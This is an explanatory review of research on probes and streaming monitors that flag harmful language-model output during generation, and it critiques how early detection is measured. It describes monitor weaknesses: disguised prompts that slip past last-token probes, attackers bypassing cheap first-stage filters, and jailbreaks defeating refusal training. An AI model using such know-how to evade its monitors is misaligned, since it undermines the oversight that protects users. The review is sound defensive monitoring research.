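# How early in a response can a probe detect harmful output?

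## What is a harmfulness probe, and what counts as early?

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as the model writes and scores how likely the output is to be harmful. What counts as harmful depends on who builds the probe. The probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is trained to detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) lists broader categories, which include sexual content, cybersecurity, animal abuse and politically sensitive material.

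Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training fails often enough, especially against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around it), that most services add a separate check on the output. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that if this check waits for the complete response, either the user has read the harmful text before the service withdraws it, or every user waits while the check runs. A monitor that works during generation avoids both problems if it can classify unfinished responses accurately enough.

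### How a model writes, and where a probe reads

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x, it draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on everything written so far:

y_t ~ p(· | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then makes one pass per new token (decoding). In both phases, every token goes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model common in this research), and each layer produces a long vector of numbers called the hidden state.

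The hidden state at token t depends only on the prompt and the response up to t, so a probe can compute its score as the model generates the response. The hidden state at the first response token already carries information about the entire prompt, so a probe that reads "one token" has access to information from far more than one token of text.

The simplest probe is a single line of arithmetic:

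s_t = σ(w·h_t + b)

Here h_t is the hidden state at token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h_t measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction of w. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts w·h_t + b into a score s_t between 0 and 1. For example, inputs of −2, 0 and 2 give scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Training finds the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless examples and does not change the language model. At run time, the monitor flags a token if s_t reaches a threshold. The first alarm is the first flagged token in a response.

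Researchers also use the word "probe" for more elaborate versions of this. Cunningham and colleagues join the hidden states of all layers into one long input and, in training, average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single unusual token can't trigger the alarm. This averaging slows detection, because a sudden change takes several tokens to show up fully. Ant Group's probe uses hidden states from three layers and adds a small attention block. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses up to 16 boundaries at once and counts a token as harmful if it falls on the wrong side of any of them.

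### Probes and guard models

The usual alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that reads text and labels it safe or unsafe. *WildGuard* (2024), a typical example, takes a template containing the user's request and the assistant's response, and generates text that labels the response as harmful or not. A guard model doesn't need access to the internals of the model it monitors, so it works on any model whose text is available.

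A guard model takes much more computation than a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a fairly small guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe takes so few because it reuses what the monitored model has already computed.

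Ant Group also timed its probe on a working server, because operation counts don't measure delay directly. The tests used 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token responses and between 1 and 32 simultaneous requests. The probe increased the average time between tokens by less than 0.5% at every load. Running it on the prompt as well delayed the first token by about 1 to 2%, though at some loads the margin of error was larger than the delay. Ant Group was measuring its own system, but the results are consistent with the operation counts.

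Some probes require more computation. *AERIC* (2026) calls a monitor "same-pass" if it uses only quantities the model has already computed during decoding, with no extra pass through the model and no calls to a guard. A plain linear probe meets this definition, but the adapted probes that De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) test in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* do not. These probes add small trainable components to the model's layers, and because the model that writes the response has to stay unchanged, the system must run those layers a second time.

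Developers also need a separate probe for each model. Ant Group had to fit one to each of 29 open models. Only the company that runs a closed model can attach a probe to it.

Streaming guard models fall between the two, since they read text but score it token by token. Li and colleagues built one, the Streaming Content Monitor, from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Like a probe, it has to classify a response before the response is finished, though it is not a probe on the model it monitors. Much of the evidence on timing comes from monitors of this kind.

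### Three labels that come apart

"Harmful" can describe a prompt, a finished response or a single token, and much confusion about early detection comes from not distinguishing these uses.

Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model declines. The prompt is harmful, but the response and every token in it are harmless. If the model instead opens with a paragraph on the history of chemical weapons treaties and then complies, the response as a whole is harmful, but roughly its first eighty tokens are not.

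Li and colleagues assembled FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompt–response pairs with labels at all three levels. Of the 18,768 pairs with a harmful prompt, 6,091, or about a third, have a harmless response. Another 160 pairs have a harmless prompt and a harmful response. Copying each prompt's label onto its response would therefore give the correct response label for 78.5% of the whole set. The exact figure reflects how the researchers built the set, partly with the help of an uncensored model, but it gives an idea of how well a monitor can score when it has only learned to recognise harmful requests.

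The difference between labelling whole responses and labelling individual tokens is even larger. In FineHarm's harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words are labelled harmful.

Yet most probes learn from labels on whole responses, because those are easy to obtain. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its response and have three other models judge it. They keep only the cases where all three agree, and use that verdict to label the hidden state at the first token. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives every token in a completion the label of the whole completion. By FineHarm's count, about two-thirds of the words in a harmful response are not harmful, so this rule would mislabel them.

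A probe can report harm already in the text or forecast whether the response will turn harmful, and the two tasks can require different scores for the same token. Cunningham and colleagues describe two responses with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training on response labels pushes the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5. They treat this as a fault because the opening is harmless, and they change the training so that tokens with low scores hardly count. But for a forecast, 0.5 is the right score if half of such openings lead to harmful responses. Their training method favours reporting over forecasting, so we should expect the probe's alarms to come later for that reason alone.

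Labelling individual tokens is hard. Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and left out the function words. Ant Group inspected the resulting labels by hand and reports substantial noise. More fundamentally, it argues that harm usually lies in how words combine, so a single token often has no stable label. Its own benchmark, SingStreamBench, labels growing prefixes instead, starting with the first sentence and adding one sentence at a time until the text becomes unsafe. The onset, the position where harm begins, is the start of the sentence that makes the text unsafe. This procedure seems better, although it can't place the onset more precisely than the start of a sentence, and the human-checked version has only 210 samples.

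### Three ways of counting tokens

The most direct measure of earliness is a fixed observation length, k, where the monitor reads k generated tokens and then decides. Wang and colleagues compare text-based monitors at lengths from 0 to 25, where k = 0 means the monitor has only the prompt. A fixed k is easy to deploy and to compare across monitors, but it doesn't indicate whether the response had become harmful by that point.

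Others report the share of the response that the monitor had read at its first alarm. Li and colleagues state that their monitor needs the first 18% of tokens on average. Shares are convenient when responses vary a lot in length, but they depend on the response's full length, which is unknown during generation. An alarm at token 6 comes after 15% of a 40-token response and after 1.5% of a 400-token one. A share also doesn't show whether the harm had already begun, an objection De Negri and colleagues raise to the 18% figure.

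The lead is the position of the probe's first alarm minus the position where the harm begins (the onset), so a negative lead means the alarm came before the harm. Measuring it requires someone to mark the onset in every harmful test response, which few evaluations have done.

Take a response of 400 tokens whose onset is at token 120, and three monitors that differ only in when they raise the alarm:

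| First alarm | Share of response read | Lead | Tokens out since the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 6 | 1.5% | −114 | 0 |
| Token 100 | 25% | −20 | 0 |
| Token 150 | 37.5% | +30 | 30 |

In a 400-token response that turns harmful at token 120, a monitor that fires at token 150 could accurately be described in a paper as one that "reads only 37.5% of the response", but 30 tokens of the harmful part have gone out by then. A monitor that fires at token 100 reads 25% of the response, which is only moderately better by that measure, but it stops the response before any harm appears. If the harmful part started at token 90 instead, the same alarm at token 100 would be 10 tokens late (a lead of +10), even though the monitor would still have read 25% of the response.

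De Negri and colleagues call an alarm before the onset an early warning and an alarm after it a detection. Only an early warning leaves time to stop or redirect the model before it writes any harmful text.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Any of these counts needs a second number beside it for how often the monitor is right. Three are common.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In streaming work, a response's score is usually the highest score among its tokens. AUROC is computed without a threshold, so it doesn't measure when a monitor would raise an alarm. A monitor whose score peaks at token 6 can have the same AUROC as one whose score peaks at token 390.

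Evaluators can also compute it over single tokens, and the two versions may rank monitors differently. Ant Group reimplemented Kelp, a rival method from Alibaba, and found that it scored higher than Ant Group's own probe on whole responses (0.991 against 0.989) but lower on tokens (0.919 against 0.948).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a given threshold, so it is low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. For instance, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge complete responses and then ran it on growing prefixes. It caught 98.4% of the harmful responses, but only 67.9% of its alarms were correct, so its F1 for the harmful class was 80.3. Its F1 for the harmless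 class was 76.9, which gives a macro-F1 of 78.6.

When one class is rare, a classifier can have high accuracy even if it detects that class poorly. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, a text classifier reached 98.9% accuracy with an F1 of 49.7. If F1 here means macro-F1, a classifier would get these scores by labelling every response harmless when about one in a hundred is harmful.

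The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses on which the monitor raises at least one alarm. For the Qwen2.5 model on prefixes, it was about 37%. This rate can be high even when the error rate per token is low, because a streaming monitor can make a mistake at every token. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, independently each time, it would interrupt about a third of harmless 400-token responses. The true figure would be lower because the scores of neighboring tokens are correlated.

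De Negri and colleagues first fix an error rate, so that they test each monitor as it would run in use. Their own experiments concern responses that get stuck in a repetitive loop, not harmful content. They set a limit on false alarms, such as 5% of the responses that do not loop, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on a separate set of data. For harmful content, where a miss can do more harm than a false alarm, they suggest that one may instead fix the share of failures that the monitor misses. But without any limit on false alarms, a monitor could get the best possible lead by raising the alarm at the first token of every response.

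## What can a probe tell before the model writes anything?

At k = 0 the model has read the prompt but written nothing, so an alarm at this point always comes before any harmful text. But most monitors at k = 0 are trained on prompt labels, so they detect harmful requests rather than predict harmful output. Whether the output is harmful also depends on whether the model complies with the request.

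On the FineHarm data from Li and colleagues, even a perfect detector of harmful prompts would be fairly mediocre at detecting harmful responses. About a third of its alarms would be false, and its F1 would be about 80.

### Probes on the prompt's hidden states

Before the model writes anything (k = 0), a probe usually reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) take this vector of 4,096 numbers from the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B and feed it to a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters. A linear probe on the same vector would have 4,097 parameters. The network reached an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0, all public safety datasets.

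The 99.1 comes from the easy part of WildJailbreak. The dataset has 261,000 prompts, many of them adversarial, but Khatri and colleagues used only the roughly 100,000 "vanilla" prompts, whose requests are undisguised. They explain that they wanted to classify intent, not detect jailbreaks. But they also name adversarial prompts as the main threat their probe should counter, and their best figure doesn't cover those prompts.

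The BeaverTails figure is hard to interpret because the dataset's labels mark whether the answer in a question–answer pair is harmful, while the method takes in prompts. If the probe received only the questions, it was predicting whether answers it didn't have would be harmful, and if it received the answers too, this isn't a result for k = 0. AEGIS 2.0 is the cleanest test because its labels apply to prompts. The probe's F1 of 83.5 is slightly above the 81.9 of WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, although WildGuard's score comes from another research group's tests. The probe still missed nearly one in five unsafe prompts.

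Khatri and colleagues also claim that their probes can flag harmful content during generation and stop the model immediately, but they don't test this. Each result comes from a single vector per input, taken at the input's last token, and no experiment scores a response as the model generates it.

A much simpler probe also does well on prompts. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fit a logistic regression to the hidden state at the final input token and report an AUROC above 0.9 across several families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even early layers gave about 0.9, which may mean that the probe can rely largely on the wording of the prompts. The paper describes the target sometimes as harmful intent in the input and sometimes as a harmful response, so it isn't entirely clear which the probe predicts.

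Their purpose was to protect models during fine-tuning, which can weaken safety training. The higher the probe's risk score, the more strongly the training process keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on harmful data from about 97% to between 1% and 9%. But the probe is switched off once training ends, so these results are little evidence of how well it would work as a monitor.

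*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looks for monitors that use little enough compute to run on all traffic. The monitors read only the prompt, partly because prompts make up most of the tokens a service processes. The researchers trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which try to obtain information about building biological weapons, and compared three ways of turning a prompt's hidden states into one score.

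The mean probe averages the hidden states over the whole prompt. It does poorly on long prompts, because 50 dangerous tokens among 10,000 contribute only 0.5% of the average. The EMA (exponential moving average) probe scores each token separately and keeps a running average that favours recent tokens:

EMA_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·EMA_{t−1}

One probe keeps a running average of its scores and takes the highest value as its final score. Five consecutive scores of 1 raise the average from 0 to 0.97, regardless of prompt length. The suffix probe instead appends a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, then reads the model's hidden state at the end of that question.

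The researchers compared these probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes, at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6% as much computation as the main model. The EMA and suffix probes did better than a classifier using 2% but worse than one using 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer did about as well as a classifier using 25%. These percentages are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential.

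The EMA probe looks most useful as a first filter that passes suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier. If the probe uses 0.1% of the strong classifier's computation and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the two together use 5.1% of the computation needed to run the strong classifier on every prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report reducing computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

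About 2,500 of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts had already drawn a harmful response from an Anthropic model, so this test is more realistic than most. But the attackers who wrote those prompts were trying to beat other classifiers, and nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. If an attacker learns to get past the low-compute first filter, the high-compute second filter never runs.

### Comparing openings without writing one

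A model's hidden states also determine how likely it is to begin with a refusal or an agreement, and a monitor can use those probabilities instead of training a classifier. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, prepare a set of refusing openings and a set of agreeing ones. For each new prompt they compute how probable the model finds each opening, without generating a response. The score is

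s(x) = ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ_agr(x)

where ℓ_ref is the average log-probability per token of the refusing openings after prompt x, and ℓ_agr is the same for the agreeing ones. For example, if the refusing openings average −0.5 and the agreeing ones −2.0, the score is 1.5. The monitor flags the prompt if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

A search algorithm builds the openings token by token on a few dozen example prompts and keeps those whose probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. The search greatly improved detection on Qwen3-8B, where handwritten openings gave an AUROC of 0.299, worse than chance, and searched ones gave 0.840. It made little difference on Qwen2.5-72B (0.912 against 0.915). Openings found on a small model generally work on larger models of the same family, but they transfer poorly between reasoning models and ordinary conversational ones.

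Across eight open models, the average F1 over five datasets ranged from 78.6 for Qwen3-32B to 86.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, both averaged 85.6. The check is also fast, because the serving software can reuse its computations for the prompt and process only the few extra tokens of each opening. This adds 3 to 15 milliseconds, compared with 24 to 246 when the software reprocesses the prompt.

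The weak spot is WildGuardTest, which Yang and colleagues included to test resistance to jailbreaks. The three models they compared against guard models scored between 80.8 and 82.1 on it, while WildGuard scored 88.9 and the largest Qwen3Guard scored 89.7.

A deeper problem with using this score to predict harmful output is that it is high when the model leans towards refusing, which is when the response is likely to be harmless. Harmful prompts that the model leans towards agreeing to get low scores, even though they are the most likely to produce a harmful response. The method detects harmful prompts because these models usually lean towards refusing them, so it should fail where refusal training fails. The drop on WildGuardTest fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

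### When the prompt disguises the request

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how well probes on the last prompt token detect disguised harmful requests. The probes follow a design from *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) and were trained only on openly harmful and ordinary harmless prompts. They detected between 96.2% and 100% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of openly harmful requests.

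Doda then placed harmful requests from a third set, SORRY-Bench, inside longer texts that disguise their purpose. Doda measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Share flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, stated openly | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests, disguised | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
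| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the disguised requests but also raise more false alarms, and the probes already flag between a quarter and a third of the XSTest prompts. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so the everyday false-alarm rate should be lower. A bigger probe doesn't reliably help either. Each probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers. When Doda raised this to 1,024, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2 to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral and fell from 63.6 to 55.7% on OLMo3.

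To see why, Doda measured how much of the difference between the missed prompts and ordinary harmless ones lies in the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. For Llama, it was 3.5% of the squared length, compared with 9.0% for the difference between openly harmful and harmless prompts. A probe that reads 64 of 4,096 dimensions would pick up about 1.6% of a random direction, so 3.5% isn't much better than chance. The missed prompts do differ from harmless ones, but mostly in parts of the hidden state that the probe doesn't read.

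Doda next ran the same probes at every position in the missed prompts. In 279 of the 696 misses, the original request appeared word for word and could be located. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request and a low score at the end of the prompt. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998 and the final score averaged 0.174. So the probe could detect these requests as the model read them, but by the last token the evidence was no longer in a form the probe could use. The request couldn't be located in the other 417 misses, so this pattern may not hold for them.

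One remedy, taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt, caught every disguised request but also flagged every XSTest prompt. Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens, so there was little reason to expect sensible scores at other positions. Anthropic's EMA probe also takes a maximum but doesn't fail so badly, probably because its training averaged over all positions and because it smooths the scores.

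Doda had more success with the whole sequence of hidden states. This method fits two statistical models of sequences (hidden Markov models), one to openly harmful prompts and one to harmless ones, and compares how well each explains a new prompt:

s = (1/T)·[log p_harm(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z_1, …, z_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens and z_t is the hidden state at token t, compressed to 64 numbers. The method caught 97 to 98% of the disguised requests and flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda rightly presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. The tests include no harmless requests in the same disguises, so the method may be reacting partly to the disguise.

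### From the request to the response

Everything in Doda's tests concerns whether the prompt contains a harmful request. Han and colleagues go a step further and estimate whether the model will comply, with a separate probe for each part:

p(harmful response) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If a request is almost certainly harmful (0.95) but the model is unlikely to comply (0.1), the combined score is 0.095. A single probe that has learned only to recognise harmful requests can't distinguish those the model will refuse from those it will answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score reached an F1 above 85 before the model wrote anything, at least 4 points higher than a single probe trained directly on whether the response was harmful. Accuracy was generally lower for the kinds of request that the model complied with more often, which is where a monitor is most needed.

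The formula is useful at k = 0 only if the prompt's hidden states reveal whether the model will comply, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They found that a probe could predict whether the model would refuse or comply before any visible thinking, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. This rise appears even when only harmful prompts are considered, so the probes must pick up more than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

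A probe's accuracy before the response depends on which token it reads. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the start of the assistant's turn. *EmoRSS* (2026) compares probes at the user's last token with probes at the last of these added tokens, just before the response. From layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of Qwen3-8B onwards, probes at the later position predict refusal better at every layer. A monitor can therefore gain some accuracy by reading the last added token instead of the user's last token, and still run before the model writes anything.

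In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) use a probe that makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the model responds as usual. They choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on a separate set of examples are correct. When the task was to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer or refuse, the probe made a prediction for 83% of WildJailbreak prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. On two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, it made a prediction for only 44% and 15% of the questions.

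The abstract of the conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* also reports that a warning system built on these probes reduces jailbreaking by 91%. I'd be careful with both figures because the 90% accuracy target depends on new prompts resembling the examples used to set the threshold, and attackers look for prompts unlike those examples. In the WildJailbreak test, the model was also explicitly instructed to refuse malicious requests, which may have made its behaviour easier to predict than in ordinary use.

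Probes seem unable to predict some properties of a response before the model starts writing. When Ashok and May tried to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, their probes did little better than chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A probe on the hidden state beat a classifier using only the prompt's words by 7.4 percentage points at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. At predicting whether an answer would be correct, the probe's advantage was at most about 3 points, which was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, while correctness depends on facts the model may not represent.

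Harmful output probably falls between these cases. Whether the model complies depends on the model itself, but whether the resulting instructions would work also depends on the outside world. A probe at k = 0 should therefore predict whether the model will try to help better than it predicts how dangerous that help will be.

Even the best probe can't always predict from the prompt alone whether a response will be harmful. A model usually draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful response three times in ten. The prompt's hidden states are the same each time, so the probe gives all ten responses the same score. The best possible score is 0.3, and any yes-or-no verdict based on it will be wrong for at least three of the ten. Only a monitor that reads some of the response can distinguish the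 harmful responses from the others.

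## How well does a probe do after one to ten tokens?

Responses to the same prompt start to differ at the first generated token, since a refusal often opens with "I" and an answer with "Here" or "Sure".

### The next-token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them for Llama-3.1-8B. It then turns the logits z into probabilities:

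p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If the model is about to refuse, tokens like "I" and "Sorry" tend to get high probabilities. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so a monitor that reads them adds very little computation. Hu, Piet and colleagues introduced an early monitor of this kind, MULI, in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), and Chen, Xia and colleagues followed with another in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025).

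Strictly, the logits for the first token belong to k = 0, because the model computes them before it draws that token. They indicate which openings are likely but not which one the model wrote.

Wang and colleagues retrained MULI to predict harmful responses and compared it with ForeSight, their own detector, which reads hidden states after the first token. On Llama-3.1-8B, MULI's average F1 over five benchmarks was 54.4 and ForeSight's was 73.1. On Qwen3-8B, the averages were 49.1 and 76.7. Hidden states should have some advantage over logits, because the model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state, so the logits can't contain any information that the hidden states don't.

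### How ForeSight works

ForeSight reads the hidden states the model produces as it processes its own first token (k = 1). All layers together give around 100,000 numbers per response, far too many for a few hundred training examples, so most of the method is about reducing them.

It starts with a separate linear classifier for each layer. The training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. For each number j in the hidden state, the method then computes

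a_j = |W_harmful,j − W_harmless,j|

which measures how strongly that number moves the verdict. It keeps the numbers with the largest a_j until they make up 35% of the total. If a layer had only four numbers, with a_j of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would keep just the first.

Many of the remaining numbers rise and fall together, so a clustering algorithm (k-means) sorts them into 2 to 20 groups per layer and averages each group. Each layer gets a weight based on its classifier's F1 on validation data, scaled from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. A small neural network takes the weighted averages from all layers and flags the response if it outputs a score of at least 0.5.

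On HarmEval, a set of harmful prompts, these steps cut the input from 92,160 numbers to 39,284 and then to 648. The number of correct verdicts on 86 test responses rose slightly, from 64 to 66 and then to 68. (The paper's ablation table seems to have its accuracy and F1 columns swapped.) The first step kept 43% of the entries, which doesn't fit the published description, because the largest entries that make up 35% of the total can't be more than 35% of all entries. The code probably differs from the description in some detail.

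Combining layers matters more. On Llama, a probe on the last layer alone averaged an F1 of 60.9, about 12 points below ForeSight.

### Results within and across datasets

The table gives ForeSight's F1 on test responses from the benchmark it was trained on, and its average F1 on the other four benchmarks.

| Training benchmark | Llama, same benchmark | Llama, other four | Qwen3, same benchmark | Qwen3, other four |
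|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 59.3 | 83.1 | 61.7 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 49.4 | 74.5 | 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 52.7 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 41.9 | 72.5 | 59.6 |

On Llama, the F1 of the detector trained on WildJailbreak falls by 14 to 29 points when the prompts come from other datasets. On this new data, it does little better than a classifier that calls every response harmless, which would score about 38 to 42 on three of the Llama benchmarks. F1 falls less on Qwen3, and a detector trained on S-Eval does no worse on new data.

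More training data would probably raise the first-token scores in the table. When Wang and colleagues pooled all five benchmarks, F1 rose from 63.4 with a quarter of the training data to 72.1 with all of it.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the first token and how much was there before it. Wang and colleagues ran their classifier, trained on first-token hidden states, at other positions without retraining it. It was less accurate at k = 0, and they conclude that the first token adds information. But a classifier trained at one position often does badly at another, even if both hold the same information. For instance, Doda's probes flagged every harmless XSTest prompt when applied to positions they weren't trained on. A fair comparison would train a second classifier at k = 0 on the same labels. On other data, the combined score of Han and colleagues reached an F1 above 85 on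 the same Llama model before it generated any tokens, so the gap could be small.

The classifier also kept working at later positions, steadily on Llama and with a decline on Qwen3.

Wang and colleagues plot F1 against the number of response tokens observed, from 0 to 25, but they vary that number only for monitors that read text. These monitors do poorly when they see only the first few tokens and improve as they see more. The plot includes only a one-token result for ForeSight, so it doesn't show how a probe improves between one token and ten.

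### Was the comparison fair?

The guard models and general-purpose language models in the comparison had ten tokens to ForeSight's one, but they had not been trained to forecast how a response would end.

Three of the monitors were also the judges that labelled the complete responses. Wang and colleagues kept only the responses on which all three agreed, so each judge always matches the label when given the full text. Given only the first ten tokens, the largest of the three, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged an F1 of just 58.8 on Llama-3.1-8B's responses. Part of that drop must come from the missing text, but Wang and colleagues also instructed the monitors to prefer "harmless" if the opening was too short or ambiguous, as most ten-token openings are. The paper is inconsistent about whether the monitors also received the user's request. The set-up section includes it, but the printed instructions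 describe the input as the opening alone.

The only text classifier trained on the same labels as ForeSight was a RoBERTa model that read the first ten tokens, and it seems to have learned almost nothing. In six of the ten settings, its scores exactly match those of a classifier that calls every response harmless. With the pooled data, its F1 was 49.84 whether it trained on a quarter of the examples or all of them. ForeSight clearly beats monitors that weren't adapted to the task, but these results don't establish that one hidden state holds more information than ten tokens of text.

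### How many harmful responses were there?

RoBERTa labeled every response harmless, so its accuracy equals the share of harmless responses in the test set. On HarmEval with Qwen3-8B, that accuracy was 98.94%, or 93 out of 94, which means the test set apparently contained only one harmful response.

ForeSight's accuracy there was also 98.94%, so it made one mistake, and its F1 was 83.06. Both figures fit a detector that caught the one harmful response and raised one false alarm:

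- F1 for the harmful class: 2·1 / (2·1 + 1) = 0.667
- F1 for the harmless class: 2·92 / (2·92 + 1) = 0.995
- macro-F1: (0.667 + 0.995) / 2 = 0.831

If ForeSight had missed that one harmful response and raised the same false alarm, its F1 would have been 49.5. Because it caught one harmful response out of one, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The best F1 in the table is therefore almost no evidence of how well ForeSight detects harm.

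The vote counts in the paper's appendix support this reading. The judges agreed on 467 of Qwen3-8B's 550 responses to HarmEval prompts, and only nine of those were harmful. One of the nine was in the test set, so ForeSight had at most eight harmful examples to learn from. CatQA with Qwen3-8B also had nine harmful responses, and its F1 of 74.5 is consistent with a detector that caught one harmful response and made two mistakes.

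Wang and colleagues describe a split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which would leave about 47 test responses, not 94. In all eight settings outside ToxicChat, the accuracies instead fit a test set of one fifth of the labelled responses, twice the stated share. Either the split was different, or the scores also cover the validation data, which were used to choose the number of clusters and the layer weights. Including the validation data would make the scores too high, though perhaps not by much, since using the same fixed settings on every benchmark lowered the average F1 on Qwen3 by only about one point.

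The same arithmetic recovers ForeSight's verdicts in five other settings, assuming that RoBERTa called everything harmless there too:

| Test set | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval, Llama | 27 of 34 | 11 of 52 |
| S-Eval, Llama | 34 of 59 | 12 of 100 |
| WildJailbreak, Llama | 16 of 29 | 11 of 73 |
| HarmEval, Qwen3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 93 |
| S-Eval, Qwen3 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 161 |
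| WildJailbreak, Qwen3 | 12 of 21 | 10 of 88 |

In total, ForeSight caught 96 of 160 harmful responses (60%) and flagged 48 of 567 harmless ones (8.5%). On Llama alone, it caught 63%, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. These results after a single token are far better than chance, but the probe is much too inaccurate to stop responses automatically.

The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because the benchmarks consist largely of risky prompts, and Wang and colleagues report that false alarms typically occur when the model answers a sensitive prompt safely or evasively. The misses include harmful answers with disclaimers and answers to jailbreaks that use role-play or hypothetical framing. However, the test sets exclude every response on which the judges disagreed (about a quarter of Llama's), and those are presumably the hardest to classify.

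ForeSight's lead over other hidden-state detectors is smaller than it looks. The paper reports an F1 of 70.49 and an accuracy of 56.09% on CatQA for Latent Guard, a detector that uses the full first-token hidden states. Macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy, so Latent Guard's figures must be F1 for the harmful class, while ForeSight's are macro-F1.

Converted to macro-F1, Latent Guard's score on S-Eval with Llama is 70.3 rather than the published 64.0, compared with 73.7 for ForeSight. On HarmEval with Qwen3, Latent Guard scores 74.5 and trails ForeSight by one false alarm. It is slightly ahead on WildJailbreak with Qwen3 (73.5 against 72.5), but ForeSight keeps a large lead on HarmEval with Llama (78.5 against 60.7). More importantly for early detection, both detectors find a signal in the first token's hidden states, even though they are quite different.

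### Predicting a probability

A yes-or-no label is an awkward target for an early forecast, because an opening, like a prompt, doesn't always settle how the response will end. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, replace it with a probability:

C_k = P(the complete response is unsafe | x, S_k)

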